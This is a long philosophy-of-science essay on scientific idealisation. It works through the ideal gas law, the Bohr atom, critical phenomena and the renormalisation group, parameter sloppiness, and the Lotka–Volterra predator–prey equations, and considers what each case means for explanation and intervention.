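Collisions between molecules are one of the factors that the explanation of Boyle's law can leave out, and *Idealisations in Economics* describes how Strevens uses this case. The standard model assumes that molecules never collide. Real molecules collide all the time, but the model still works, which indicates that collisions do not matter here. In kinetic theory, the pressure depends on the molecules' average squared speed, which collisions leave unchanged because one molecule gains whatever energy the other loses. (In a dense gas, collisions do raise the pressure,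 because each molecule takes up space and leaves the others less room.) For Strevens, then, saying that "the molecules never collide" is a way of conveying the truth that their collisions make no difference to the pressure.

Strevens reads such statements loosely, as we do when somebody calls Brazil triangular. In an example from Weatherson, an economist explains why four neighbouring petrol stations charge the same price by assuming that drivers can compare prices at no cost. Here "no cost" means a cost close enough to zero for the question being asked. Someone explaining why petrol stations put up large price signs would need a stricter reading, because the signs are there to reduce that cost.

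On this reading, the simple law survives because removing irrelevant detail improves an explanation. In half a litre of carbon dioxide, the forces between molecules do make a difference, so a good explanation must include them. The theory easily accounts for both facts, but only if the question is about the approximate pressure, as it usually is when people ask why a gas pushes back. Attraction always affects the exact pressure, so "the forces make no difference" can explain why the pressure about doubles in the larger vessel but not why it rises by a factor of 1.99.

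Doyle, Egan and colleagues point out in *Non-Factive Understanding* that without some interaction between its molecules, a gas would not settle into equilibrium, and its temperature and pressure would not be well defined. So interactions make a difference to whether the gas law applies at all. Strevens could answer that he is explaining the pressure of a gas that has already settled. That is reasonable, but it means that anyone who calls a factor irrelevant must say what it is irrelevant to.

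### A pattern that detail would hide

Angela Potochnik goes further than Strevens and allows scientists to idealise away factors that do make a difference. *Idealization and Many Aims* summarises her 2017 book, *Idealization and the Aims of Science*, which argues that any event has many causes, but people understand and control events by grasping simple patterns. These patterns are causal in Woodward's sense, meaning that they show how changing one thing would change another, over some range of circumstances and with some exceptions. A can of hairspray left in a hot car fits the pattern of the gas law, since its pressure rises with its temperature. It also fits the pattern of the greenhouse effect, since sunlight enters through the car's windows more easily than infrared radiation leaves. Which pattern explains the event depends on what somebody wants to know, and a scientist has to misdescribe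 other things to show either pattern clearly.

A mole of almost any gas has nearly the same pressure at the same volume and temperature. PV = nRT captures this pattern with a single constant, R, whereas the van der Waals equation needs different values of a and b for each gas.

Potochnik argues in *Abandoning Veritism* that denying the forces between molecules is more informative than not mentioning them. By describing the gas as simpler than it is, scientists indicate that its actual forces do not stop it from fitting the pattern.

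Potochnik and Strevens would disagree about a mole of carbon dioxide in five litres at 300 K. The ideal gas law gives a pressure 2.5 per cent too high, so attraction between the molecules makes a difference that an ordinary gauge could detect. Strevens would have to say that the law explains only the approximate pressure. Potochnik thinks the law can explain the pressure of such a gas, provided that the gas does not depart too far from the law and the person asking cares about the pattern the law describes.

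Her main evidence is that scientists keep explaining things with the ideal gas law when more realistic equations are available. She argues that if they were after truth, they should switch to those equations. But people also keep old tools because they are quick to use, and a rough truth is still true after somebody finds a more precise one. The van der Waals equation also does little to hide the pattern, because both corrections become negligible as the volume grows, whatever a and b are. The claim that detail hides the pattern is far more convincing for a list of the positions of 10²³ molecules than for two constants.

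Dense gases are a different problem for Potochnik. She accepts that the ideal gas law breaks down at high pressures and low temperatures, and she holds that understanding a pattern includes understanding its limits. That seems right, but nobody can find those limits by studying point molecules, because they depend on the molecular sizes and forces that the idealisation removed.

Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, agrees with Potochnik that the inaccuracy is useful in itself. She dislikes the idea that such models compensate for human weakness, and thinks that good models, like calculus, extend what people can find out. Just as a paint sample draws attention to its colour and away from its size, PV = nRT draws attention to the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Elgin argues against using a more accurate equation and ignoring the parts that don't matter. She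 cites the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should not give more information than the occasion requires, because someone who hears the full virial series will assume that the extra terms matter.

Elgin also infers that if calculations with the gas law hold up for a real gas, there is reason to think the forces between its molecules are negligible at that level of precision. This inference is risky, because a model can also work when two neglected factors offset each other. The gas law is accurate for a mole of carbon dioxide in one litre at 715 K only because attraction and molecular size each shift the pressure by around 3 bar out of 59, in opposite directions. At 300 K in the same vessel, the two effects no longer cancel. The law's success at 715 K was therefore no evidence that the forces were negligible. Strevens's argument about collisions needs the same caution.

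### Help from outside the explanation

Other philosophers accept that point molecules are useful but deny that they are part of the explanation. Potochnik calls these philosophers veritists, who hold that an explanation has to be true or approximately true. Christopher Pincock argues that a genuine explanation consists of true propositions, and that idealisations contribute in some other way. Insa Lawler holds that idealisations enable understanding without being part of its content. Kareem Khalifa compares them to scaffolding that helps people reach an approximately true explanation.

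An explanation of the squeezed gas that would satisfy them is easy to write. The molecules are so far apart, compared with their size and the reach of their forces, that the pressure depends almost entirely on how hard and how often they hit the walls. Halving the volume doubles the rate of hits on each unit of wall area. This explanation contains no false assumptions. A student may need to imagine the molecules as points to follow the reasoning, but can drop that assumption afterwards. The explanation also stops applying where it should, in a dense gas, because the molecules there are no longer far apart.

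Currie, in *Big Dragons on Small Islands*, a review of Potochnik's book, argues that scientists say a great deal that is true about patterns, even if they say little that is strictly true of phenomena. Potochnik agrees, but replies that scientists set out to explain the gas, not the pattern, and that no real gas is made of point-sized molecules.

Khalifa has also argued on the other side. With Yannick Doyle, Spencer Egan and Noah Graham, he defends the view that a falsehood can sometimes give understanding that no more accurate replacement would improve. Doyle and colleagues rest their case on a derivation of the gas law from statistical mechanics. It starts with a sum over every possible state of the gas, in which each state has an energy E:

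Z = Σ exp(−E/kT)

If the molecules do not interact, each can be anywhere in the vessel whatever the others are doing. The number of states open to each is proportional to the volume, so for N molecules Z is proportional to V^N. The pressure follows from how Z changes with volume:

P = kT d(ln Z)/dV = NkT/V

If the molecules interact, their energy depends on all their positions at once. A sum over every arrangement then replaces V^N, so the short derivation cannot get past its first line. Deleting the assumption that they do not interact therefore leaves no explanation. A possible substitute is the virial series, which physicists can derive with the forces included. Its extra terms shrink as the volume grows, leaving the ideal gas law.

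Doyle and colleagues reply that this route also involves an idealisation, because the terms vanish completely only in an infinitely large gas. That reply is weak, because dropping a small term is an approximation in Norton's sense, which doesn't require an infinite gas. For a mole of carbon dioxide in 25 litres, the first extra term is only −0.005.

Their better reply is that the virial derivation explains why the forces are irrelevant, but the simple derivation makes their irrelevance easier to see, takes far less calculation, and has been more useful for building new models. Their most surprising example is liquid helium. When physicists treat it as a quantum gas of non-interacting particles, they get a transition to a new state at 3.3 K, and real helium becomes a superfluid at 2.17 K. The assumption is far from true of a liquid, but it led to the right kind of prediction.

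By this stage, the two sides differ little. Doyle and colleagues even allow that truth may be the final aim, with falsehoods valuable only as a means to it. The two sides still disagree mostly about whether a false sentence counts as part of an explanation or as an aid to it, and facts about how gases behave seem unlikely to settle that.

False assumptions play a clearer part in explaining how real gases differ from an ideal gas. Jebeile and Kennedy (2015), in *Explaining with Models*, use a case from astrophysics to show that comparing a real system with an idealised model can reveal what matters in the real system. The throttling valve is another such case. A gas of non-interacting points would leave the valve at the same temperature as it entered, so the cooling of real nitrogen must come from something the points lack.

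### Whether anyone has to check

Several of these arguments depend on somebody knowing that the forces are negligible. In her 2017 book, Potochnik calls idealisation "rampant and unchecked", meaning that scientists put little effort into removing their idealisations or even controlling their influence. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan doubted in 2019 that a thorough check is even possible. They argued that philosophers who ask for one imagine that scientists begin with the real world in full detail, simplify it, and can then undo the simplifications. Scientists more often start with a simple model and add to it, so they have no full version to go back to.

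Luo and Chua accept that nobody has a complete description of anything, so they conclude that checking a model should not require one. A check need only show that the model is close, in the respects that matter for its purpose, to a more realistic description, which may also be idealised. They describe three procedures for checking this, and the Bohr atom illustrates how much each can establish.

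In Niels Bohr's 1913 model of hydrogen, one electron travels round a fixed nucleus in one of a set of permitted orbits. The electron obeys Newton's mechanics but, contrary to the physics of the time, gives off no radiation while it stays in its orbit. It emits light only when it drops to a lower one. Bohr used these assumptions to calculate the Rydberg constant, which fixes the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines, and his value matched the measured one to three figures.

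Luo and Chua use the term "intra-model de-idealisation" for finding a quantity that the model sets to an unrealistic value and correcting it. A nucleus that never moves is in effect infinitely heavy. Giving it its real mass, about 1,836 times the electron's, lowers the constant by 0.05 per cent. Spectroscopists could detect this change by comparing hydrogen with ionised helium, which also has one electron. They found that the constant for helium is 4.0016 times that for hydrogen, which is the ratio the model predicts with moving nuclei, whereas fixed nuclei would make it exactly 4.

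Luo and Chua's own example is the electron's speed, which is 1/137 of the speed of light in the lowest orbit. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity to the model and, as Vickers recounts, derived a formula for hydrogen's fine structure, the splitting of its spectral lines into close components. For slow electrons, the formula reduces to Bohr's.

Some idealisations have no such quantity to adjust. Collin Rice argues in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* that false assumptions often distort a model as a whole, so nobody can correct them one at a time. Robert Batterman holds that some infinite idealisations, such as those in the theory of phase transitions, cannot be removed. In such cases, Luo and Chua propose inter-model de-idealisation, looking for the same feature in a different, more realistic kind of model.

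Luo and Chua use black holes as an example. The earliest models assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that the singularity at the centre was a product of that assumption. In the 1960s Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved, without assuming symmetry, that singularities occur under much more general conditions. Luo and Chua also allow comparisons between different fields of physics, such as between gravitational and electromagnetic waves, if the resemblance is physical and not merely mathematical.

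If we apply this procedure to the Bohr atom, the energy levels pass the check but the orbits fail it. Erwin Schrödinger's quantum mechanics of 1926 gives hydrogen the same energy levels as Bohr's model, but has no orbits. Alisa Bokulich thinks the model still explains the hydrogen atom, as a fiction that nobody can turn into quantum mechanics by correcting it.

Measurement de-idealisation compares a series of improved models with a series of measurements. It tests whether the remaining errors shrink as physicists refine the model, and whether those errors have a pattern that suggests the next refinement. A single good match is weak evidence. Newton's theory at first gave only half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns, which led some astronomers to doubt his law of gravity. Alexis Clairaut then carried the calculation one step further and obtained the missing half. The Bohr atom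 did well by this standard for some years, but physicists gave up on it even before Schrödinger's theory arrived, because no refinement could remove some of its errors.

Sommerfeld's success shows how little a good match with experiment can prove. His correction had a sound theoretical motive and agreed with experiment, but the electron does not travel in an ellipse. In 1928 Paul Dirac's relativistic quantum theory gave exactly the same energy levels for hydrogen without orbits, and with an electron spin that Sommerfeld did not know about. Sommerfeld's case is a serious problem for McMullin, who took such successes as evidence that a model has the structure of its object roughly right. It is less of a problem for Luo and Chua, who claim only that a check justifies using a model for certain features and within certain limits.

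Luo and Chua seem to be right that physicists check their idealisations. Potochnik's remark is more plausible if checking means proving that everything left out is unimportant, which is how they read her. But their examples all come from physics, where there is often a more exact theory to compare with. Potochnik takes many of hers from evolutionary biology, where a biologist may assume an infinite population simply to ignore the effects of chance.

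### Using the explanation at the piston

Suppose an engineer must decide whether to rely on PV = nRT before compressing a gas. On Cartwright's view, she should look to causal claims that someone has tested on similar apparatus. That is safe advice, but it offers little guidance when the apparatus is new. On McMullin's view, and on Luo and Chua's, she should first estimate the correction to the law and compare it with the error she can tolerate.

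The engineer would have to estimate the correction for the outcome she cares about, though. The ideal gas law gets the pressure of nitrogen in an ordinary room almost exactly right but predicts none of the cooling when the gas expands through a valve. On Strevens's theory, a factor makes a difference only to a particular outcome, so the forces between molecules can be irrelevant to the pressure and decisive for the temperature. She therefore has to check whether they matter for each action she is considering.

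Potochnik's causal patterns also suit someone who wants to intervene, because they describe what would happen if something were changed. But Potochnik holds that the purpose of an explanation determines which departures from the truth are insignificant, and the pressure at which a vessel bursts doesn't depend on what anyone wants to explain. When the purpose is to act, the consequences of being wrong have to determine how much error is tolerable.

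The veritists' disagreement over what belongs in an explanation matters in practice here. An engineer who has learned that the pressure doubles because the molecules are far apart has a reason to ask how far apart they will be after she compresses the gas. If she had learned only to treat the molecules as points, she would have no such reason, and she could not work out from PV = nRT that carbon dioxide at 300 K starts to liquefy at 67 bar.

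## Phase transitions and why unlike materials obey the same coarse law

When carbon dioxide begins to liquefy at 300 K and 67 bar, a liquid with a density of 679 kilograms per cubic metre collects beneath a gas with a density of 269. At higher temperatures the two densities are closer, and they become equal at the critical point, 304.1 K and 74 bar.

Simple gas laws are inaccurate near the critical point. Even the van der Waals equation gives the wrong shape for the curve along which the liquid and gas densities converge. Yet substances with little in common at the molecular level follow the same law near their critical points. Physicists can explain why, and their explanation is probably the clearest account in any science of when a coarse description can ignore detail. It leaves some practical questions about each material unanswered.

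### One exponent for fluids and magnets

Let τ be the distance below the critical temperature as a fraction of that temperature, (Tc − T)/Tc. Close to the critical point,

liquid density − gas density = Aτ^β

The constant A differs from one fluid to another. The power β is a critical exponent, and for ordinary fluids it is close to 0.33.

Span and Wagner's equation for carbon dioxide allows a rough check. Between 290 K and 300 K, τ shrinks by a factor of 3.4, and the difference in density falls from 633 to 411 kilograms per cubic metre, a factor of 1.54. These two factors give an exponent of about 0.35, and measurements nearer the critical point give values closer to 0.33. The van der Waals equation implies an exponent of 0.5, which would have made the density difference fall by a factor of 1.85.

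Magnets have critical points too. Iron loses its magnetisation at about 1,043 K. In some crystals the atoms' magnetic moments can point only one way or the other along a single axis, and the magnetic order of these crystals also disappears with an exponent near 0.33.

| System or theory | Exponent β |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fluids | about 0.33 |
| Magnets with a single axis | about 0.33 |
| Ising model in three dimensions | 0.326 |
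| Magnets whose moments can point in any direction | about 0.37 |
| Ising model in two dimensions | 0.125 (exactly 1/8) |
| Simple averaging theory | 0.5 |

### The Ising model

The physicist Ernst Ising studied the model that bears his name in the 1920s. It consists of a grid with a "spin" s at each site, which is either +1 or −1. The energy of an arrangement of spins is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ − B Σ sᵢ

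The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring spins and the second over all the spins. J is the strength of the interaction between neighbours, and B is an external magnetic field. Each arrangement has a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT). Neighbouring spins that point the same way lower the energy, so most spins line up at low temperatures, while at high temperatures they are disordered.

In a magnet, the spins represent the magnetic moments of atoms. In a fluid, +1 represents a small cell that contains a molecule, and −1 represents an empty cell. This describes carbon dioxide poorly, because its molecules don't sit on a grid.

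Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, begin with a single spin, whose average value in a field is tanh(B/kT). The simple averaging theory extends this to a whole grid by replacing each spin's actual neighbours with their average value, m. With z neighbours, the effect is that of a field of strength zJm, so

m = tanh(zJm/kT)

Below a temperature of zJ/k this equation has nonzero solutions, and expanding it for small m gives m² ≈ 3τ. The magnetisation therefore varies as the square root of τ, and the exponent is 0.5 in any number of dimensions.

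The true behaviour depends on the dimension. A one-dimensional chain has no transition above absolute zero, and in two dimensions the exponent is 1/8. The averaging theory fails because neighbouring spins fluctuate together. Butterfield and Bouatta describe this with the correlation length ξ, which is roughly the distance over which spins are correlated. As the temperature approaches its critical value, ξ grows without limit. Patches of aligned spins then occur at every size, so no local average is typical of the whole.

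### Grouping the spins into blocks

If a system has patches of every size, it should look much the same from close up and from far away. Leo Kadanoff used this idea in the 1960s, and Kenneth Wilson later developed it into what physicists call the renormalisation group. The procedure has three steps:

1. Divide the grid into blocks and give each block a single spin, for instance by majority vote.
2. Find the energy formula for the block spins, by adding up the probabilities of all the original arrangements that lead to each arrangement of blocks. The new formula may contain interactions that the old one lacked, such as one between diagonal neighbours.
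3. Rescale the grid so that the blocks are as far apart as the original spins were, and start again.

The second step is easy to carry out for three spins in a row if we keep the outer two and eliminate the middle one. Write K for J/kT. Adding the weights for the two possible values of the middle spin gives 2cosh(2K) if the outer spins agree and 2 if they disagree. A direct interaction K′ between the outer spins has the same effect if

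K′ = ½ ln cosh(2K)

K′ is always smaller than K, so repeating the step weakens any interaction toward zero, and the chain therefore has no phase transition.

In two dimensions, several bonds connect each block to the next, and this strengthens the interaction between blocks. An exact calculation produces an endless list of interactions. A crude approximation, which Kadanoff and Alexander Migdal developed, keeps only one, and the formula becomes K′ = ½ ln cosh(4K). Two systems that start out almost alike then move apart:

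| Rounds of grouping | K, starting at 0.300 | K, starting at 0.310 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0.292 | 0.320 |
| 4 | 0.269 | 0.348 |
| 6 | 0.211 | 0.437 |
| 8 | 0.096 | 0.745 |

The first system is slightly too warm to be magnetic, and on larger scales it looks more and more disordered. The second is slightly cooler and looks more and more ordered. Between them, near 0.305, is a value that the procedure leaves unchanged, called a fixed point. (The exact critical value for a square grid is 0.441, so the approximation is useful only for showing how the procedure works.)

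Near a fixed point, each round multiplies a small deviation by b^y, where b is the width of a block in spins. Physicists call a deviation relevant if y is positive, which makes it grow, and irrelevant if y is negative, which makes it die away. In the Ising model, only two deviations grow: the magnetic field and the distance from the critical temperature. (In a fluid, pressure roughly takes the place of the magnetic field.) An extra interaction between diagonal neighbours shifts the critical temperature, but once the temperature is adjusted to compensate, the interaction's remaining effects die away.

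The two growth rates determine the exponent. In d dimensions,

β = (d − y_B)/y_T

where y_B belongs to the field and y_T to the temperature. In two dimensions these are 15/8 and 1, which gives 1/8. In three they are about 2.482 and 1.587, which gives 0.326. Carbon dioxide and a one-axis magnet share an exponent because their differences are all irrelevant in this sense. Physicists say that they belong to the same universality class.

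### Changing the material or its dimensions

Batterman wrote in 2001 that one can alter basic features of a system "even quite considerably" without changing its critical behaviour (quoted in Casini and Dardashti, *How Theoretical Explorations Explain*). Replacing carbon dioxide with water, for example, leaves the critical exponent unchanged but raises the critical temperature from about 304 K to 647 K.

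An engineer who extracts caffeine from coffee beans with carbon dioxide has to keep the gas above its critical temperature. The exponent doesn't determine that temperature, and neither does the Ising model unless someone supplies a value of J for the material. The universal law does determine a proportional effect, though the engineer has to know the critical temperature to use it. Halving the distance to that temperature shrinks the difference in density between liquid and gas by about 20 per cent in any fluid, whereas the averaging theory gives 29 per cent.

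Swapping fluids also replaces the system instead of intervening on it, so changes to a single sample are better examples. Applying a magnetic field to a magnet removes the sharp transition, because the field is relevant. An experimenter can also make a magnetic film thinner. Butterfield and Bouatta explain that the film changes from three-dimensional to two-dimensional behaviour when the correlation length becomes comparable with its thickness. If the correlation length grew as it does in carbon dioxide, a film ten nanometres thick would make this change within roughly 0.4 K of the critical temperature.

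Someone who knows the universality class therefore knows which interventions can change the exponent. Changes of dimension or symmetry can, as can some long-range forces, but most changes to the molecules can't. A good fit to undisturbed fluids would reveal much less. However, this knowledge applies only near the critical point, and the quantities engineers most often need still depend on the material.

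### Whether the explanation needs infinitely many particles

Statistical mechanics calculates a system's properties from its free energy, −kT ln Z, where Z is the same kind of sum over states that gives the gas law. In the Ising model with finitely many spins, this sum is finite and smooth, so no quantity calculated from it can jump or have a sharp corner. But thermodynamics defines a phase transition by a jump or a corner. Physicists get these jumps and corners by letting the number of particles and the volume go to infinity together at a fixed density, called the thermodynamic limit. They did not accept this easily, and at a 1937 meeting in memory of van der Waals, Hendrik Kramers put the matter to a vote.

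Water boils in a kettle with finitely many molecules, whereas the thermodynamic limit takes the number of molecules to infinity. Craig Callender argued in 2001 that taking this limit too literally leads to mistakes. Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, disagreed and defended the infinite idealisation as essential. He also discussed a drop breaking off from a liquid, which he regards as a genuine physical discontinuity. Batterman (2008), in *Idealization and modeling*, compared the fluid equations for breaking drops with simulations of individual molecules, and concluded that treating the liquid as continuous is "explanatorily ineliminable".

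Norton replies that physicists use the limits of properties and don't need an infinite system. He illustrates the difference with shapes whose ratio of surface area to volume changes as they grow:

- A capsule of radius 1 becomes longer and longer. The ratio approaches 2, which is also the ratio for an infinitely long cylinder, so the infinite shape is a good guide to long capsules.
- A sphere of radius r expands evenly. Its ratio is 3/r, which approaches zero, but no infinite sphere exists to have a ratio of zero, because its surface would have to be infinitely far from its centre.
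- A sphere of radius 1 stretches in one direction into a long ellipsoid. The ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The ellipsoid approaches the same infinite cylinder as the capsule, whose ratio is 2, so the infinite shape is a poor guide to long ellipsoids.

Infinite physical systems can go wrong in the same way. Norton shows that an infinite chain of masses joined by springs can start moving spontaneously from rest, violating conservation of energy, although no finite chain can. He also notes that renormalisation works only on finite systems. Grouping reduces the number of spins by a definite factor and leaves the sum over states unchanged, but neither fact is useful if the number and the sum are infinite. The procedure approaches the critical point through ever larger finite systems. Norton says that if experiments established a true discontinuity in a kettle, they would refute the atomic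 theory of matter.

Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, accepts that a strictly sharp transition requires the limit, but argues that a weaker form of the same behaviour appears before the limit is reached. A cold magnet in a slowly reversing field is an example. A single spin follows the smooth curve tanh(B/kT). A hundred spins that stay aligned act like one spin a hundred times as strong, so they reverse over a range of field a hundred times narrower. With 10²⁰ spins the curve is still smooth, but no instrument could distinguish it from a jump. Butterfield endorses Paul Mainwood's proposal that a finite system has a phase transition if the limit of its free energy has a sharp feature and the system is large enough. The proposal leaves "large enough" vague, but the ordinary word "boil" is vague too.

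In their introduction to a set of papers on infinite idealisations, Fletcher and colleagues quote Elay Shech's names for the two camps, "essentialists" and "dispensabilists". The dispensabilists seem to have the better case on phase transitions. Patricia Palacios argues that thermodynamics remains reducible to statistical mechanics even for continuous transitions, where physicists take two infinite limits. Batterman's examples show that a complete list of molecular positions would not explain why so many different drops or fluids behave alike. That is a reason to leave out detail, but leaving it out does not obviously require an infinite idealisation.

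Physicists can also calculate where the infinite model will fail, which is an unusual advantage for anyone who wants to intervene. It fails when the correlation length reaches the size of the sample. In a one-centimetre cell of carbon dioxide, this would happen only within about a ten-billionth of a degree of the critical temperature, and gravity would disturb the experiment well before the temperature got that close. In a sample a few nanometres across, the transition is visibly rounded.

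### Explaining with a caricature

The Ising model looks nothing like carbon dioxide, so its success is a problem for the view that models explain by resembling their targets. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that such a model is explanatory because the details in which it differs from real systems can be shown to be irrelevant, not because it resembles those systems.

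Their main example is a simulated fluid whose particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and follow simple rules when they collide. Averaged over many particles, the flow through a pipe is fastest in the middle and falls off towards the walls along a parabola, as in a real liquid. Batterman and Rice say that a renormalisation argument puts the simulation and real fluids in one universality class, and shows that its members all have local interactions, conserved quantities such as momentum, and the right symmetry. The grid is hexagonal to meet the symmetry condition. An earlier simulation on a square grid did not behave like a real fluid because its flow depended on the direction of the grid lines.

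*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* sets out and tries to answer three objections that Lange raised in 2015. First, if the model explains the fluid because both belong to one class, the fluid should equally explain the model, and no scientist reasons that way. Second, membership of the class seems to be just another common feature, so the account may be no different from the view it was meant to replace. Third, leaving a fluid's symmetry unexplained does not by itself make an explanation of the fluid's behaviour by that symmetry incomplete.

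The defence is that Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern across many systems, not the behaviour of one fluid. This answers the first objection fairly well, since the explanation then doesn't rest on the model or any single fluid. It is less convincing against the second, because systems in the same universality class do have something in common, even if it is how they behave under repeated grouping and not what they are made of. But Lange's point doesn't remove the need to demonstrate irrelevance. An engineer who knows only that the simulation resembles water in a pipe can't tell whether it will still do so after she changes the fluid or the pipe. A proof that most details are irrelevant would help her decide.

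King (2025), in *Abstraction, Explanation, and Effective Field Theories*, stays closer to the fuller theory. An effective field theory describes particles only below some energy limit and leaves out heavier particles that have little influence there. King proposes that if a fuller model explains a phenomenon, an abstract version explains it too, provided that scientists can reach the abstract version by omitting or merging details of the fuller one, and can still derive the phenomenon from the abstract version. Scientists can then use the abstract model in place of the fuller one, and refer to the fuller one to see which details they can safely omit.

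His example is the muon, a heavy relative of the electron that decays in about two millionths of a second. In the Standard Model of particle physics, the decay involves a W boson, which is about 760 times as heavy as the muon. Enrico Fermi's older theory has no W boson and treats the decay as happening at a single point. This omission changes the calculated decay rate by only about one part in a million. But Fermi's theory fails when physicists collide particles with enough energy to produce W bosons.

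King does not claim that this works everywhere. If nobody knows the fuller theory, there is no explanation to preserve. Physicists who treat the Standard Model itself as an effective theory and look for what lies beyond it are in this situation. Most sciences, including biology and economics, are in a similar one because they rarely have a trusted detailed model from which to derive a simpler one.

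### Measuring which details matter

Many complicated models behave as if most of their parameters were irrelevant, even where nobody knows how to group their parts into blocks. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) asked whether this behaviour has the same source as universality in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*. *Invariance before structure* (2026) calls the behaviour parameter-space compression and distinguishes it from the compression of a system's states, as when block spins replace the original spins.

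Their tool is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in a model's parameters alters the observations that it predicts. If P(x) is the probability of observing x, the entry for parameters θᵢ and θⱼ is

gᵢⱼ = −Σ P(x) ∂² ln P(x)/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ

The matrix defines independent combinations of parameters, each with an eigenvalue. A combination with a large eigenvalue is called "stiff", because changing it slightly has a noticeable effect on the observations. The observations hardly depend on a combination with a small eigenvalue, called "sloppy", so estimating it takes a great deal of data.

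Machta and colleagues first studied particles that hop along a line. At each step a particle stays where it is or moves up to three places left or right, and seven parameters give the probabilities of these moves. An observer who looks after one step can measure all seven equally well, and every eigenvalue is 1. After several steps the eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude. The stiffest combination is the rate at which particles appear or vanish, followed by the average drift and then the diffusion constant, which measures how fast the particles spread. The rest affect only finer features of the distribution, such as its lopsidedness.

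Their formula for late times shows how quickly the details fade. If the observer waits a hundred times as long, the eigenvalue for the rate of creation grows by a factor of 1,000 and the one for drift by a factor of 10. The one for diffusion falls to a tenth, and the next eigenvalue to a thousandth.

Suppose all seven moves are equally likely in one system, while in another the particles never move exactly two places and the other five moves are equally likely. The average squared distance per step is 4 in both. After one step the systems are easy to tell apart, because only the first has particles two places from the start. After a hundred steps both have spread into nearly the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20 places, and their densities at the centre differ by less than a tenth of a per cent. An intervention that turned one system into the other would therefore have almost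 no effect on the later distribution, but one that added a slight bias towards the right would have a large effect. This is because drift grows in proportion to time, while spread grows only as the square root of time.

The second test used an Ising model of 64 by 64 spins at its critical point, with 13 parameters for the magnetic field and for interactions between near and more distant neighbours. Machta and colleagues coarsened the observations by looking at only half the spins, in a chequerboard pattern, then at half of those, and so on. Two eigenvalues hardly shrank, while the others became smaller at each stage. Those two corresponded to the magnetic field and the distance from the critical temperature, the same two parameters that grow under renormalisation.

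Neither model was sloppy when observed in full detail. The hierarchy appeared only as the observations became coarser. This supports the idea that the irrelevance of most parameters depends on what someone measures as well as on the system. Machta and colleagues compared these results with models of radioactive decay, a neural network and signalling inside cells, whose eigenvalues also spread over many orders of magnitude. Estimating a parameter combination whose eigenvalue is ten billion times smaller than that of the stiffest combination would require ten billion times as much data.

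This is encouraging for interventions, but only within limits. The matrix describes only small changes to the parameters, so a combination that is sloppy now may matter after a large change, such as blocking every hop to the left. The user also has to care about the same coarse outcome that the observer measured. A filter that catches particles after their first step would work differently in the two hopping systems, even though their distributions after a hundred steps are almost identical.

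## Predators, prey and pesticides

During the First World War, when few fishing boats worked the Adriatic, sharks, skates and their relatives made up an unusually large share of the catch. The Italian zoologist Umberto D'Ancona found this in the records of three fish markets. Mahaffy (2010), in *Lotka-Volterra Models*, gives the percentages for Fiume (now Rijeka, in Croatia):

| Year | Predators' share of the catch |
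|---|---|
| 1914 | 12% |
| 1915 | 21% |
| 1916 | 22% |
| 1917 | 21% |
| 1918 | 36% |
| 1919 | 27% |
| 1920 | 16% |
| 1921 | 16% |
| 1922 | 15% |
| 1923 | 11% |

D'Ancona asked his father-in-law, the mathematician Vito Volterra, why less fishing should favour the predators. Volterra answered with a pair of equations that the American Alfred Lotka had reached separately. The equations do not describe any real sea accurately, and ecologists lack a trusted detailed theory of the Adriatic, like the one physicists have for carbon dioxide, that they could use to estimate the equations' errors. But the equations also imply that spraying a crop can leave a farmer with more pests, and something like this later happened in California's orange groves.

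### The equations and a dose of poison

Let V be the number of prey and P the number of predators. The Lotka–Volterra equations are

dV/dt = rV − aVP
dP/dt = baVP − mP

Without predators, the prey multiply at a rate r. Each predator kills a fraction a of the prey per unit of time, and each kill adds b predators. Without prey, the predators die off at a rate m.

Both populations hold steady when both right-hand sides are zero. The first equation can be written as V(r − aP) = 0, so if there are any prey, P* = r/a. The second becomes P(baV − m) = 0, so V* = m/(ab). Oddly, the steady number of predators depends on the growth rate of the prey, and the steady number of prey depends on the death rate of the predators.

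Suppose r is 1 and m is 0.5 per year, a is 0.01 and b is 0.1. The balance is then 500 prey and 100 predators. Now suppose the prey are insects on a crop, and a farmer sprays a poison that adds 0.2 to each species' death rate. Then r falls to 0.8 and m rises to 0.7, so the new balance is 700 pests and 80 predators.

Populations that start away from the balance circle around it for ever, but Volterra (1928), in *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species*, proved that their averages are the same as the balance. Dividing the first equation by V gives

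d(ln V)/dt = r − aP

Over a full cycle V returns to its starting value, so the left side adds up to zero and the average of P is r/a. The second equation gives the average of V in the same way. Volterra concluded that destroying both species in proportion to their numbers raises the average number of prey and lowers that of predators. Philosophers and ecologists now call this the Volterra principle. Fishing destroys both species in this way, and the war reduced fishing. With the numbers above, predators are 10 per cent of all animals when people remove both species at a rate of 0.2, and 17 per cent when they stop.

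The farmer would not see the principle at work immediately, and anyone who judged the spray by its first season would call it a success. Both species decline just after spraying starts, and after about a year the pests are down to roughly 450. By then there are too few predators to control them. The pest population returns to 500 after two years and later peaks above 1,000, in a cycle that averages 700.

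It also matters which animals the poison kills. If it kills only the predators, the averages are 700 pests and 100 predators. If it kills only the pests, the averages are 500 and 80. The farmer then gains nothing in the long run, because the extra deaths only leave the predators with less to eat. "Spray the crop" is therefore ambiguous as an intervention unless we specify what the spray does to each species.

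### What the equations leave out or get wrong

Volterra was open about his simplifications. He treated the number of animals as a continuous quantity, let births happen at every moment instead of in seasons, and ignored differences of age and size. He also set aside the weather and the time of year. Other false assumptions are built into the terms of the equations:

- Prey never run short of food or space, however many there are.
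- A predator's appetite has no limit, so doubling the prey doubles what it eats.
- Predators and prey meet at random, with nowhere to hide.
- The predators eat nothing else, and nothing else eats the prey.

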